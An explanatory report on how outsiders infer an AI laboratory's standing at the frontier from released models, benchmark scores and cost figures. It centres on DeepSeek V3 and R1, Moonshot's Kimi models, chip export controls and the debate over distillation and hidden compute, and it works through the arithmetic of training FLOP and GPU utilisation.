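# Inferring a rival's position at the AI frontier from its released models and cost claims

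## What outsiders can and cannot observe about an AI laboratory

Governments, investors and competing companies often want to know how close an AI laboratory is to the frontier, the level of the most capable AI systems in existence. Outsiders can rarely count a laboratory's chips or try its unreleased models, so they rely on the models, technical reports, prices, test scores and occasional cost figures it publishes. In the best-known attempt, in January 2025, investors and journalists tried to judge how close the Chinese company DeepSeek was to the frontier.

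DeepSeek, owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its model R1 on 20 January. R1 works through a problem at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did, and in DeepSeek's own tests it roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competition programming. Within a week, DeepSeek's app led Apple's US chart of free apps. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell by almost 17%. The fall erased about $589 billion of market value (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*), the largest one-day loss any company had suffered.

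The news coverage repeated one cost figure. Nusca (2025) reported in *DeepSeek*, a Fortune newsletter, that the new model had taken two months and cost under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost OpenAI. Channels TV's *Nvidia loses nearly 600bn in value as Chinese AI firm jolts shares* (2025) compared $5.6 million with the billions that US technology companies had put into AI as a whole. TechSpot attributed the exact figure, $5.576 million, to R1.

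The figure is for V3, not R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had given it a month earlier as the assumed rental price of the chips for V3's training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, a blog note by the software developer Willison, immediately picked it out as the report's most interesting detail, but no crash followed, so the number alone probably did not move the market. R1's scores and the app's popularity were the news, and the number made that news worrying. The New York Sun's *China’s Bargain-Basement DeepSeek Deep Sixes Artificial Intelligence Stocks on Wall Street* called the figure misleading because it covered only the training of V3. Much of the other commentary judged the whole laboratory from one line in a technical report, then judged American spending on that basis.

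### Three quantities behind one question

A laboratory's frontier position, its standing relative to the leaders, depends on its total compute, its training method and the capability of its best model. "Compute" means both computing power and the amount of calculation done with it. Outsiders cannot observe the training method directly, so they usually judge it by comparing a model's performance with the compute used to produce it. They therefore try to estimate three quantities: the laboratory's total compute, the compute used for a particular model, and the capability of its best model.

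A laboratory may have access to far more chips than it uses for one training run. TechSpot gave a figure of 2,048 chips for DeepSeek's training run. The same article cited a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the same generation, shared with High-Flyer. Both figures could be right, because a laboratory also needs chips for experiments, failed attempts, its next model and its users.

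How much a laboratory gains from a better method also depends on its total compute. According to Nusca's newsletter, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, said that there are many ways to turn compute into better performance and that American companies were better placed to use them because they had more advanced chips. If he is right, a cheap and good Chinese model is evidence about method, but it is little evidence about who will gain most once everybody has copied that method.

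### How a laboratory makes a model, and how outsiders count the work

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training gradually adjusts. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, which for V3 contained 14.8 trillion tokens. Post-training then turns this "base" model into a usable one, commonly in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

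Pre-training took most of the compute for V3, but post-training can change what a model can do out of proportion to the compute it uses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, with rewards only for correct final answers and a fixed format. During this training, the accuracy of the experimental version, R1-Zero, on a US high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, using a small fraction of the chip time that V3 had needed. An observer who tracked only the size of pre-training runs would have missed this improvement.

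Laboratories usually report training effort in GPU-hours. A GPU (graphics processor) is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one such chip working for one hour. The unit is easy to price but depends on the chip, since an hour on a fast one buys more calculation than an hour on a slow one. The more neutral unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A widely used rule of thumb gives the total for pre-training:

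training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training process works out the correction. The rule leaves out some of the work that long texts cause, but it is good enough for comparing models. A second route starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

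Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. If a laboratory publishes both the model's size and its GPU-hours, outsiders can test the claim by checking whether the two figures imply a plausible utilisation.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are "active", meaning used on any one token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Large parts of such a model are split into many blocks, called experts, and a small component, called the router, sends each token to a few of them. In V3 the router picks 8 out of 256, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes, while a shared expert processes every token. The router chooses afresh for each token in each layer that has experts, so the experts are less neatly specialised in subjects such as mathematics or coding than popular accounts sometimes suggest. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its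 implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the design through a Google translation system of 2020 and a French open model, Mixtral, and concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden development.

This distinction explains a comparison that impressed people at the time. Willison noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, eleven times as many as V3, even though Llama has fewer total parameters. But Llama uses all 405 billion of them on every token, while V3 uses only a small part of its own, and the two models trained on about the same amount of text. The rule of thumb gives roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3, which is also a ratio of eleven. So nearly all of the saving in GPU-hours corresponds to the smaller active part of V3. The achievement in method is that V3 performed as well as it did with so few active parameters, and confirming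 that requires running the model.

### What a release puts into outsiders' hands

A laboratory can release a model by publishing its weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run, test and alter it. Such a model is called open-weight. The laboratory can instead keep the weights private and sell access through an API, an interface through which customers send requests to the laboratory's servers. Running a trained model for users in this way is called serving. Many Chinese laboratories both publish weights and sell API access.

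Open weights let an outsider count a model's parameters and test a version that does not change, whereas a company that offers a model through an API can change it, or add tools around it, without notice. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) could report blind comparisons in which developers preferred it to leading US models for one kind of coding. Moonshot had promised the weights for 27 July. Until then, outsiders could not inspect the model or verify Moonshot's claim that it had 2.8 trillion parameters. Even published weights do not reveal how many runs failed before the final model or how many tokens it trained on, and the rule of thumb for training compute requires the token count as well as the parameter count.

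A high score can partly reflect distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek openly trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces generated with its own models. Distillation can also be unintentional. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A distilled model has the ability it shows, but part of the credit for that ability, and part of the compute behind it, belongs to the teacher model.

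Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data, which may let the model recall an answer instead of working it out. DeepSeek filtered out texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, removing about six million in mathematics alone, but concedes that such a filter cannot catch paraphrases. Held-out benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, reduce the problem, but most scores in a laboratory's own report come from public tests.

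| Published item | Quantity it bears on | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Capability of that model; compute behind it, through its size | Parameter counts and behaviour, fully |
| Number of training tokens | Compute behind one model | Very little |
| GPU-hours and cost | Compute behind one model | Whether they fit the model's size and token count |
| Benchmark scores | Capability of the released model | Whether the test gives the same result again; contamination only in part |
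| API prices, usage limits, outages | Total compute, through the share that serves users | The price and the service, but not the profit margin or the number of chips |

No row gives total compute directly, and none covers a model that the laboratory has kept to itself.

### The chips and the export controls

Export controls give Chinese laboratories a further reason to say little about hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. The declared purpose is to keep advanced computing from the Chinese military, but the controls also limit how much compute Chinese laboratories can assemble for frontier models. This is why a Hangzhou laboratory's cost figure set off a policy argument within days. Some people concluded that if a leading model needed so few chips, the controls had failed. That conclusion requires an estimate of total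 compute, which the cost figure does not provide.

Five chip names recur in this dispute. The H100 is the Nvidia chip behind many American models of 2023 and 2024, and US rules bar its sale to China. The H800 is the version Nvidia made for China under the first rules. It is about as fast as the H100 at AI arithmetic but slower at exchanging data with other chips, and the US barred it too in October 2023. The H20, which replaced it in the Chinese market, is much slower at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. All three belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. US rules already barred the next generation, Blackwell, from China when it went on sale. Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips and the main Chinese alternative.

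Evidence about chips is easy to overinterpret. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the DeepSeek-V4 models on a large cluster of Huawei Ascend chips. This is evidence about whether Huawei's hardware can handle post-training at that scale, but it does not establish which chips DeepSeek used for pre-training.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and point estimates

A lower bound is a value that the true value cannot fall below, and an upper bound is one it cannot exceed. A point estimate is a single best guess, which may be too high or too low. A released model provides the clearest lower bound on a laboratory's capability, because the laboratory can do at least what that model shows. This bound would still hold if the laboratory turned out to have had a better model for months. A laboratory's internal frontier is the best model it has, released or not, and no release puts an upper bound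 on it.

The lower bound that a released model sets on its maker's ability is only as reliable as the test used to measure the model. If contamination inflated the score, the model is less capable than the score suggests. If much of the model's capability came from distillation, it shows what its maker can do with a stronger model to learn from, which may be more than the maker could do alone.

If the GPU-hours are accurate and the rental price is fair, DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure is both a lower bound and an upper bound, on different quantities. It is a lower bound on the value of the resources that went into V3, because it excludes research. It is an upper bound on the minimum cost of a final training run for a model of V3's quality, at a laboratory that already knows the recipe. The upper bound was news to DeepSeek's competitors. Much of the commentary in January 2025 mistook the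 lower bound for a point estimate of the cost of building a laboratory like DeepSeek.

Useful upper bounds are scarcer than lower bounds. The number of advanced chips in China would cap how many any one Chinese laboratory could own, but smuggling makes that number uncertain, and a laboratory can also rent chips abroad. Most available figures are therefore point estimates, such as SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also estimates that DeepSeek's best model trails the frontier by about three to six months, based on reasoning tests against models that American companies had already released.

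### The releases that recur

- DeepSeek V3, December 2024: the open-weight model to which the $5.576 million figure belongs.
- DeepSeek R1, January 2025: the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3's base.
- DeepSeek V4, April 2026: an open-weight preview in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb makes about three times V3's pre-training compute. V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion active.
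- Kimi K2 and K3, from Moonshot AI: *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) dates an updated K2 to September 2025, K2.5 and K2.6 to January and April 2026, and K3 to 16 July 2026. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists K3 with 104 billion active parameters.
- The GLM series, from the Beijing company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai): GLM-5.1 was among the open models against which DeepSeek measured V4.
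- The Qwen series, from Alibaba: a family of many sizes, several of which served as the base for DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1.

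## Four readings of the Chinese releases

People interpret the same weights, scores and cost figures in four ways. Some conclude that Chinese laboratories have almost caught up, and did so cheaply. Others accept the cost figures but think most commentators compared them with the wrong thing. A third group suspects that undeclared chips, or the outputs of American models, explain much of the laboratories' success. A few doubt that public evidence can settle the matter. Many commentators hold more than one of these views, and most prominent commentators have a stake in the answer.

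### Near parity at low cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* attributes the small number of GPU-hours to engineering, in particular to designing the model, the training software and the use of the hardware together. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which takes less memory and allows faster calculation than a 16-bit format. It also had chips exchange data while they calculated, which largely hides the H800's main weakness, its slow links between chips. The company reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved state, so by its account none of the 2.788 million GPU-hours went to training that it later discarded. It claimed "performance comparable to leading closed-source models", including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

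Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was impressed by how few chips DeepSeek had used. In a comment that Willison reproduced, he wrote that this level of capability was supposed to need clusters of nearer 16,000 chips, and that the newest clusters had closer to 100,000. DeepSeek had used 2,048. If V3 also did well in informal tests and in the user rankings then under way, he wrote, it would be "a highly impressive display of research and engineering under resource constraints". He was praising what DeepSeek's engineers did with their hardware and did not estimate the company's total spending.

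Moonshot makes a similar claim about its engineering but is more cautious about cost. In November 2025 the press reported that its Kimi K2 Thinking model had cost $4.6 million to train, the number people most often quote as proof of Moonshot's efficiency. In *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, Lv (2025) quotes the chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replying that this "is not an official number" and that the true cost is hard to quantify because research and experiments make up a major part of it. The company said that it trained on H800s and got as much as it could out of each one. The South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips* reports a Moonshot executive saying that US rivals had the company "outnumbered" in high-end chips.

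Some analysts think the scarcity of chips made Chinese AI developers more efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary published two days after Nvidia's shares fell, argues that Chinese engineers were finding ways to make better use of limited computing resources, and that the controls may therefore be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow.

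DeepSeek's later models add to the evidence on efficiency. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's V3.2 needed when working on a million-token text, and 10% of the memory for storing what it has already read. Because DeepSeek published the design and the weights, outsiders can calculate such savings themselves. In DeepSeek's own tests, the much smaller V4-Flash roughly matched GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro at reasoning when given a large token budget for thinking. These savings are in running a model, so they don't show what V4 cost to train.

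The claim of near parity in capability became more common during 2026. In July, after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article appeared in the South China Morning Post and discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper. In October, Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the best Chinese models 3% behind their US rivals, compared with 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May (*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, The Business Times, 2026). Lea took his figures from LiveBench, a public ranking on which DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

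Lea himself warned that such rankings shift, and only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Analysts also cannot use a difference of 2.3 points on one test to work out how many months separate two laboratories.

Others who looked at V4 in the spring saw no narrowing of the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that DeepSeek compared V4 with American models about half a year old, which fits existing estimates of a US lead of roughly seven months. In its article *DeepSeek V4*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, quoted DeepSeek's estimate of a three-to-six-month gap and added, "we think it feels further". V4.1 Flash came out several months after these comments, so Lea could be right about September even if they were right about April.

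### True figures, wrong comparison

Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) argues in detail that people had misread a true figure. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, so he was writing about a competitor. He also states that his main goal is to defend export controls on chips.

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's $6 million figure but rejected the comparison with the billions that US companies had spent, because it sets the cost of one training run against the budgets of whole companies. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier and was still better than V3 in many tests, especially at real-world coding. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to US models 7 to 10 months older for a good deal less money, but that the difference in cost was far smaller than the press had reported.

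He then worked out how much cheaper V3 ought to have been. As engineers find better methods, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls, by his estimate about fourfold a year. A model as good as Sonnet should therefore have cost three to four times less by the end of 2024. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, he judged, by an amount equivalent to halving the training budget. Multiplying the two effects gives the saving that nobody should find surprising:

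expected saving ≈ 4 (a year of progress) × 2 (lower quality) = 8

If Sonnet cost $45 million to train, V3, at $5.6 million, was about eight times cheaper, as the trend predicted. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper, and DeepSeek had done slightly worse than the trend. Amodei therefore called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

The verdict depends heavily on the yearly rate, and Amodei calls fourfold a guess. His team published an estimate of 1.68 in 2020. At that rate, the expected saving is only a factor of 3.4, and a model five times cheaper would be well ahead of the trend. He has reasons to prefer the higher number, because the old estimate leaves out better hardware and more efficient engineering, and progress has probably sped up since. But outsiders cannot check what Sonnet cost, and the factor of two is his judgement of a rival's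 model.

Amodei's policy argument also depends on his claim that when a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, companies spend the same amount or more to build a better model, because a better model is worth so much. On this reasoning, V3's efficiency makes chips more valuable to DeepSeek and strengthens the case for denying them to China.

He also thought R1 was less of an innovation than V3, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that small sums still bought large gains. Several companies could therefore build good reasoning models for the moment, but he predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending grew. That prediction now looks doubtful. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek said V4's reasoning was three to six months behind the frontier, a smaller gap than one would expect if the leaders had pulled away. The prediction could still be right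 about models that the leaders have not released.

Epoch AI, a research group that does not sell models, took much the same view of V3. Soon after R1 came out, it found V3's reported cluster and cost consistent with the model's design, saw "no evidence they are underreporting costs", and estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind. Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much compute as V3 and done much worse on benchmarks, so some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated its compute. Epoch AI attributed the difference to improvements in V3's architecture, and possibly in its data.

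Lennart Heim, who works on AI and computing power, and Sihao Huang made a related case in a guest post for ChinaTalk. They called DeepSeek's achievements "genuine and significant" and thought its costs unsurprising given how quickly algorithms had been improving. They wrote that better algorithms have an "access effect", which lets smaller companies reach a given capability, and a "performance effect", which lets companies with large clusters build better models than before. The performance effect is the advantage that Brundage saw for American companies.

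Heim and Huang also thought it too early to declare the export controls a failure. The H800 was about as good as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes, so they thought serious restrictions began only when the US barred H800 exports to China in October 2023, and Chinese data centres were still running on chips from before that date. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Heim and Ashley Lin describe V3's low cost as a "perceived cost reduction" and reject the conclusion that the controls had backfired.

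Some of this group's best evidence comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Heim and Huang quote him as saying that his side needed twice the computing power for the same results, and that using data less efficiently doubled this to four times. "Our problem has never been funding," he added; "it's the embargo on high-end chips." He probably wouldn't have said this if he believed that his company had reached parity through efficiency.

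### Hidden chips and borrowed outputs

People who suspect hidden inputs accuse DeepSeek of having far more chips than the V3 figures suggest, some of them illegal. They separately accuse it of training on the outputs of American models.

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the estimate of 50,000 chips. It compared quoting V3's pre-training cost to taking one item from a product's bill of materials and calling it the cost of the product. The firm thought that about 10,000 of DeepSeek's chips were H100s, which US rules had never allowed into China. It noted that DeepSeek had published no compute figure for R1, and inferred that the figure would have revealed more chips than the company's account implied. It also said that some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

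Epoch AI found that DeepSeek published results for both R1 and o1 on eleven benchmarks, and that o1 scored higher on six of them. This contradicts the complaint by Patel and colleagues that DeepSeek left out the benchmarks on which R1 was not leading. DeepSeek may still have chosen tests that suited it, as any laboratory can.

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China took up both accusations. Its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), calls it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation, and says the model "appears" to run on Nvidia hardware and "reportedly" uses tens of thousands of chips under export restrictions. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), states without qualification that DeepSeek trained on material it had unlawfully obtained from American models. It raises the number of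 chips to over 60,000, still with a "reportedly". John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said that "we now know" that DeepSeek had exploited US models. Because the press release is more certain than the report about distillation, it matters which of the two is cited.

The committee's summary refers to chips that are "currently restricted", which is a weaker charge than smuggling. China could buy H800s legally until October 2023, and Amodei noted in January 2025 that H20s were still legal. According to the law firm Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), the US Commerce Department imposed new restrictions at about the time of the committee's report. A chip restricted that April could well have been legal when DeepSeek bought it. Nvidia called DeepSeek's advances "fully export control compliant", in a statement that Amodei quotes. Legality matters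 much more to the committee than to somebody estimating DeepSeek's frontier position. Because a smuggled H100 does the same arithmetic as a legal one, that estimate depends on how many chips DeepSeek has.

The epigraph to the committee's executive summary quotes an unnamed American AI executive who says that the US lead is "closer to three months" than to eighteen. The harshest official critics of DeepSeek's methods thus put forward one of the smallest estimates of the gap, which is surprising but makes sense if their aim is to show a threat. It also means that someone can be suspicious of a model's inputs and still take its capability seriously.

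The accusation about outputs has since spread. In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told the same committee that DeepSeek was engaged in "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and had developed "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026, citing Bloomberg). OpenAI also referred to accounts that it associated with DeepSeek employees, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the House committee adds Google, Anthropic and xAI to the companies that accuse Chinese rivals of distillation. The security association ASIS International reports that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic told another House committee that they had detected such activity from China.

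ASIS International also describes a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, whose version of the argument is the most useful for judging capability. He argued that foreign companies that distil on an industrial scale can sell models that cost far less to build and seem to match American ones on certain tests. If he is right, the low cost is misleading because someone else paid for the teacher model, and the high score is misleading because the copy is good mainly at what the benchmarks measure. Evidence that the cost is misleading is not evidence that the score is.

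DeepSeek denies part of this. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that any answers from OpenAI's models in the last phase of pre-training came in unintentionally with the web pages. The denial is about how DeepSeek made the base model in 2024, while OpenAI's memo is about continuing efforts in 2026 to train later models, so both companies could be telling the truth. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek for customers, and the logs that would support their accusations belong to them.

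### Too little evidence to tell

The last view has fewer committed supporters, and its best arguments come from people who also hold one of the other views. Heim and Huang make its central point, that leading US companies "keep the best of their capabilities private" while Chinese companies share their progress openly. If so, anyone who compares released models is comparing China's best with less than America's best.

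Release dates can also misstate the gap between labs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, about six months before V3. But by Amodei's account Anthropic trained Sonnet roughly between January and April of that year, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December. The gap between the training periods is about 7 to 11 months, which is presumably the source of his "7-10 months". It is longer than the gap between releases because Anthropic waited longer than DeepSeek to release its model. Companies also time releases for effect. Heim and Huang believe that DeepSeek launched R1 during President Trump's inauguration to shake American confidence, and they point out that scores for a preview version had been public since November.

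Inputs are no easier to determine. Amodei accepted the $6 million figure but added in a footnote that nobody could be completely sure of it, because outsiders cannot verify the token count. The SemiAnalysis estimate and the committee's figure for DeepSeek's chips both rely on reporting that outsiders cannot check.

Published weights still show the minimum their developer can do, even if it has better models it has not released. Heim and Huang cite unreleased models to argue that the US is further ahead than it looks. That argument holds only if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, and the difference may be shrinking. In April 2026 ChinaTalk described V4's open release as an exception to "a recent trend of Chinese AI labs moving away from open source". If Chinese companies also start keeping their best work private, outsiders will be unsure about both sides and will not know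 which one they are underestimating more.

### Which views fit together

The argument that people misread a true cost figure can hold even if DeepSeek has a large stock of chips, since one training run need not use them all. Amodei himself uses the reported 50,000 chips to argue that DeepSeek never had much less hardware than its American rivals, and Patel and colleagues cite the same fourfold yearly fall in costs that he does. Heim and Huang suggest that the large stock may explain the low figure, since DeepSeek probably needed many chips for the trial and error through which it learned to train models more efficiently.

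Hidden inputs would undermine Amodei's argument only if they went into V3 itself. If DeepSeek used many more GPU-hours than it reported, V3 was more expensive than he assumed and falls further behind the trend. If much of V3's quality came from the outputs of American models, his calculation compares the cost of training a model largely from scratch with the cost of training one with help, and no longer measures DeepSeek's skill.

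The near-parity reading can be right about efficiency and wrong about capability. V4, for example, handles long texts far more efficiently than its predecessor, yet DeepSeek itself places it months behind the leaders. But if distillation contributed a lot to DeepSeek's models, the reading is wrong, at least as investors understood it in January 2025. If DeepSeek needed OpenAI's models to build its own, the cost of OpenAI's models should be counted as part of the cost of DeepSeek's.

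### The points in dispute

Much of the quarrel comes down to questions of fact:

- Did V3's final run really take about 2.8 million GPU-hours? Both the claim of low-cost parity and Amodei's comparison with the trend start from that number.
- How many chips could DeepSeek use, of what kinds, and when did it get them? The total bears on its ability to train the next model, and the dates bear on whether the export controls were working.
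- How fast does the cost of a given capability normally fall? At fourfold a year V3 looks ordinary, and at 1.68 it looks exceptional.
- How much compute went into turning V3 into R1? Patel and colleagues infer a large amount from DeepSeek's silence, while Epoch AI estimates about $1 million.
- How much of the Chinese models' capability comes from the outputs of American models, and could their makers have reached the same level without them?
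- Do Chinese models keep their scores on tests that their makers could not have seen or selected? If the scores fall much further than those of American models, the 3% gap on LiveBench is too small.
- How long does each side keep a finished model before releasing it, and how much better are the models that it never releases?

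## Checking the reported training cost of DeepSeek V3 and R1

The $5.576 million figure is the product of two numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* counts 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and prices each hour at an assumed rent of $2. Anyone who finds the rent too low can change it: at $3 an hour the same work costs $8.4 million. The hours are the part worth checking. DeepSeek splits them by stage:

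| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier work, including "ablation experiments". In these, engineers train a version of a model, usually a small one, with one component changed or removed to find out what that component contributes. A laboratory needs many such trials before it can risk two months of chip time on an unusual design.

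The post-training line is small partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from examples written by an internal R1-series model. The table has no line for training that model.

American laboratories have published similar figures. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips to train. At $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, less than the reported cost of V3.

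### From the model's size to the speed of the chips

Pre-training accounts for 96% of the hours, so the check can concentrate on it. The rule of thumb for training compute gives the amount of calculation:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The reported hours give the chip time:

2.664 million GPU-hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds

Dividing the first by the second gives the speed at which each chip must have worked:

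3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 343 trillion operations per second

The H800 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, whose fastest version has a theoretical peak of about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format BF16 and twice that in the 8-bit format FP8. V3's training therefore ran at about 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication in 8 bits and the rest in more precise formats, so the fairest peak to compare against is between the two, probably nearer the 8-bit one.

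The rule of thumb slightly understates the computation required. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. Most of the difference is probably attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. The higher figure raises utilisation to 39% of the 16-bit peak. Zhao, Deng and colleagues work at DeepSeek, so their figure refines the calculation but does not independently confirm it.

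Epoch AI did the same calculation in early 2025 and got 23% of the 8-bit peak instead of 17%, because it assumed a slower version of the H800 that plugs into an ordinary server slot. The V3 report describes servers in which fast direct links join eight chips, which suggests that DeepSeek used the faster version and supports the 17% figure.

Whether 35% is believable depends on what other laboratories achieve. Two of the runs in *Buy versus Build an LLM* make good comparisons, because their developers publish far more about their training than DeepSeek does: Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and Apertus, from Swiss public universities. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's own compute figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within about 5% of what the rule of thumb gives. The same division then works for all four:

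| Model | Training FLOP | Reported GPU-hours | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (pre-training) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million | 35% |
| Apertus-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 6 million | 29% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 1.4 million | 24% |

These percentages are rough, since some of the reported hours may include more than the main run, but V3's is well within the range of the others. One would expect V3 to do worse because it is a mixture-of-experts model, and its chips spend time sending tokens to experts on other chips. The other three models are dense, meaning they use every parameter on every token. But V3's 8-bit arithmetic should make it faster, and the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

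Most people who doubted the figure in January 2025 thought it was too low, but Epoch AI thought the real puzzle was "why it was so expensive", given how little arithmetic the model needed. It attributed the expense to moving data between chips, which it estimated could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run if DeepSeek had done nothing to reduce the traffic or overlap it with computation.

The wall-clock time fits as well. DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, for each trillion tokens. At that rate, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, and the other two stages bring the total to about 57. This is a weak test, because anyone can calculate the days from the GPU-hours and the number of chips. But it does show that a cluster of the stated size could have finished in time for a release in late December if training began by the end of October.

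### What if the tokens or the hours were wrong?

Of the main inputs, outsiders can fully check only the parameter count. Epoch AI showed how to do most of it from the short configuration file that comes with V3's weights. The model has 58 layers with experts, 256 selectable experts in each layer, and three blocks of numbers per expert, each 2,048 by 7,168:

58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion

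That leaves about 17 billion of the 671 billion parameters outside the selectable experts, and the model uses nearly all of these on every token. It also uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, which adds about 20 billion. The sum is 37 billion, which matches the figure DeepSeek reported.

For the number of tokens, the GPU-hours and any failed attempts, outsiders have DeepSeek's word. The calculation limits how far that word could be wrong, but less tightly than it may seem. Suppose that DeepSeek had understated the tokens, the hours or both by half:

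| Assumption | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak | Pre-training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as reported | 35% | 17% | $5.3 million |
| Twice the tokens, same hours | 69% | 35% | $5.3 million |
| Same tokens, twice the hours | 17% | 9% | $10.7 million |
| Twice the tokens, twice the hours | 35% | 17% | $10.7 million |

Training on twice the reported tokens in the same hours would have been an extraordinary feat of engineering for a mixture-of-experts model on chips with slow links. The chips' peak 8-bit speed makes it theoretically possible, but it would mean DeepSeek's engineers were more capable than the reported figures suggest, and the cost would be unchanged. If training instead took twice the reported hours for the same tokens, the chips were poorly utilised, which is quite possible for a model of this kind and could not be detected from the weights.

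The utilisation check tests whether the reported tokens and hours fit each other, so it cannot detect an error that shrinks both in proportion, such as halving each. The reported token count is at least ordinary, since Apertus trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama on slightly more.

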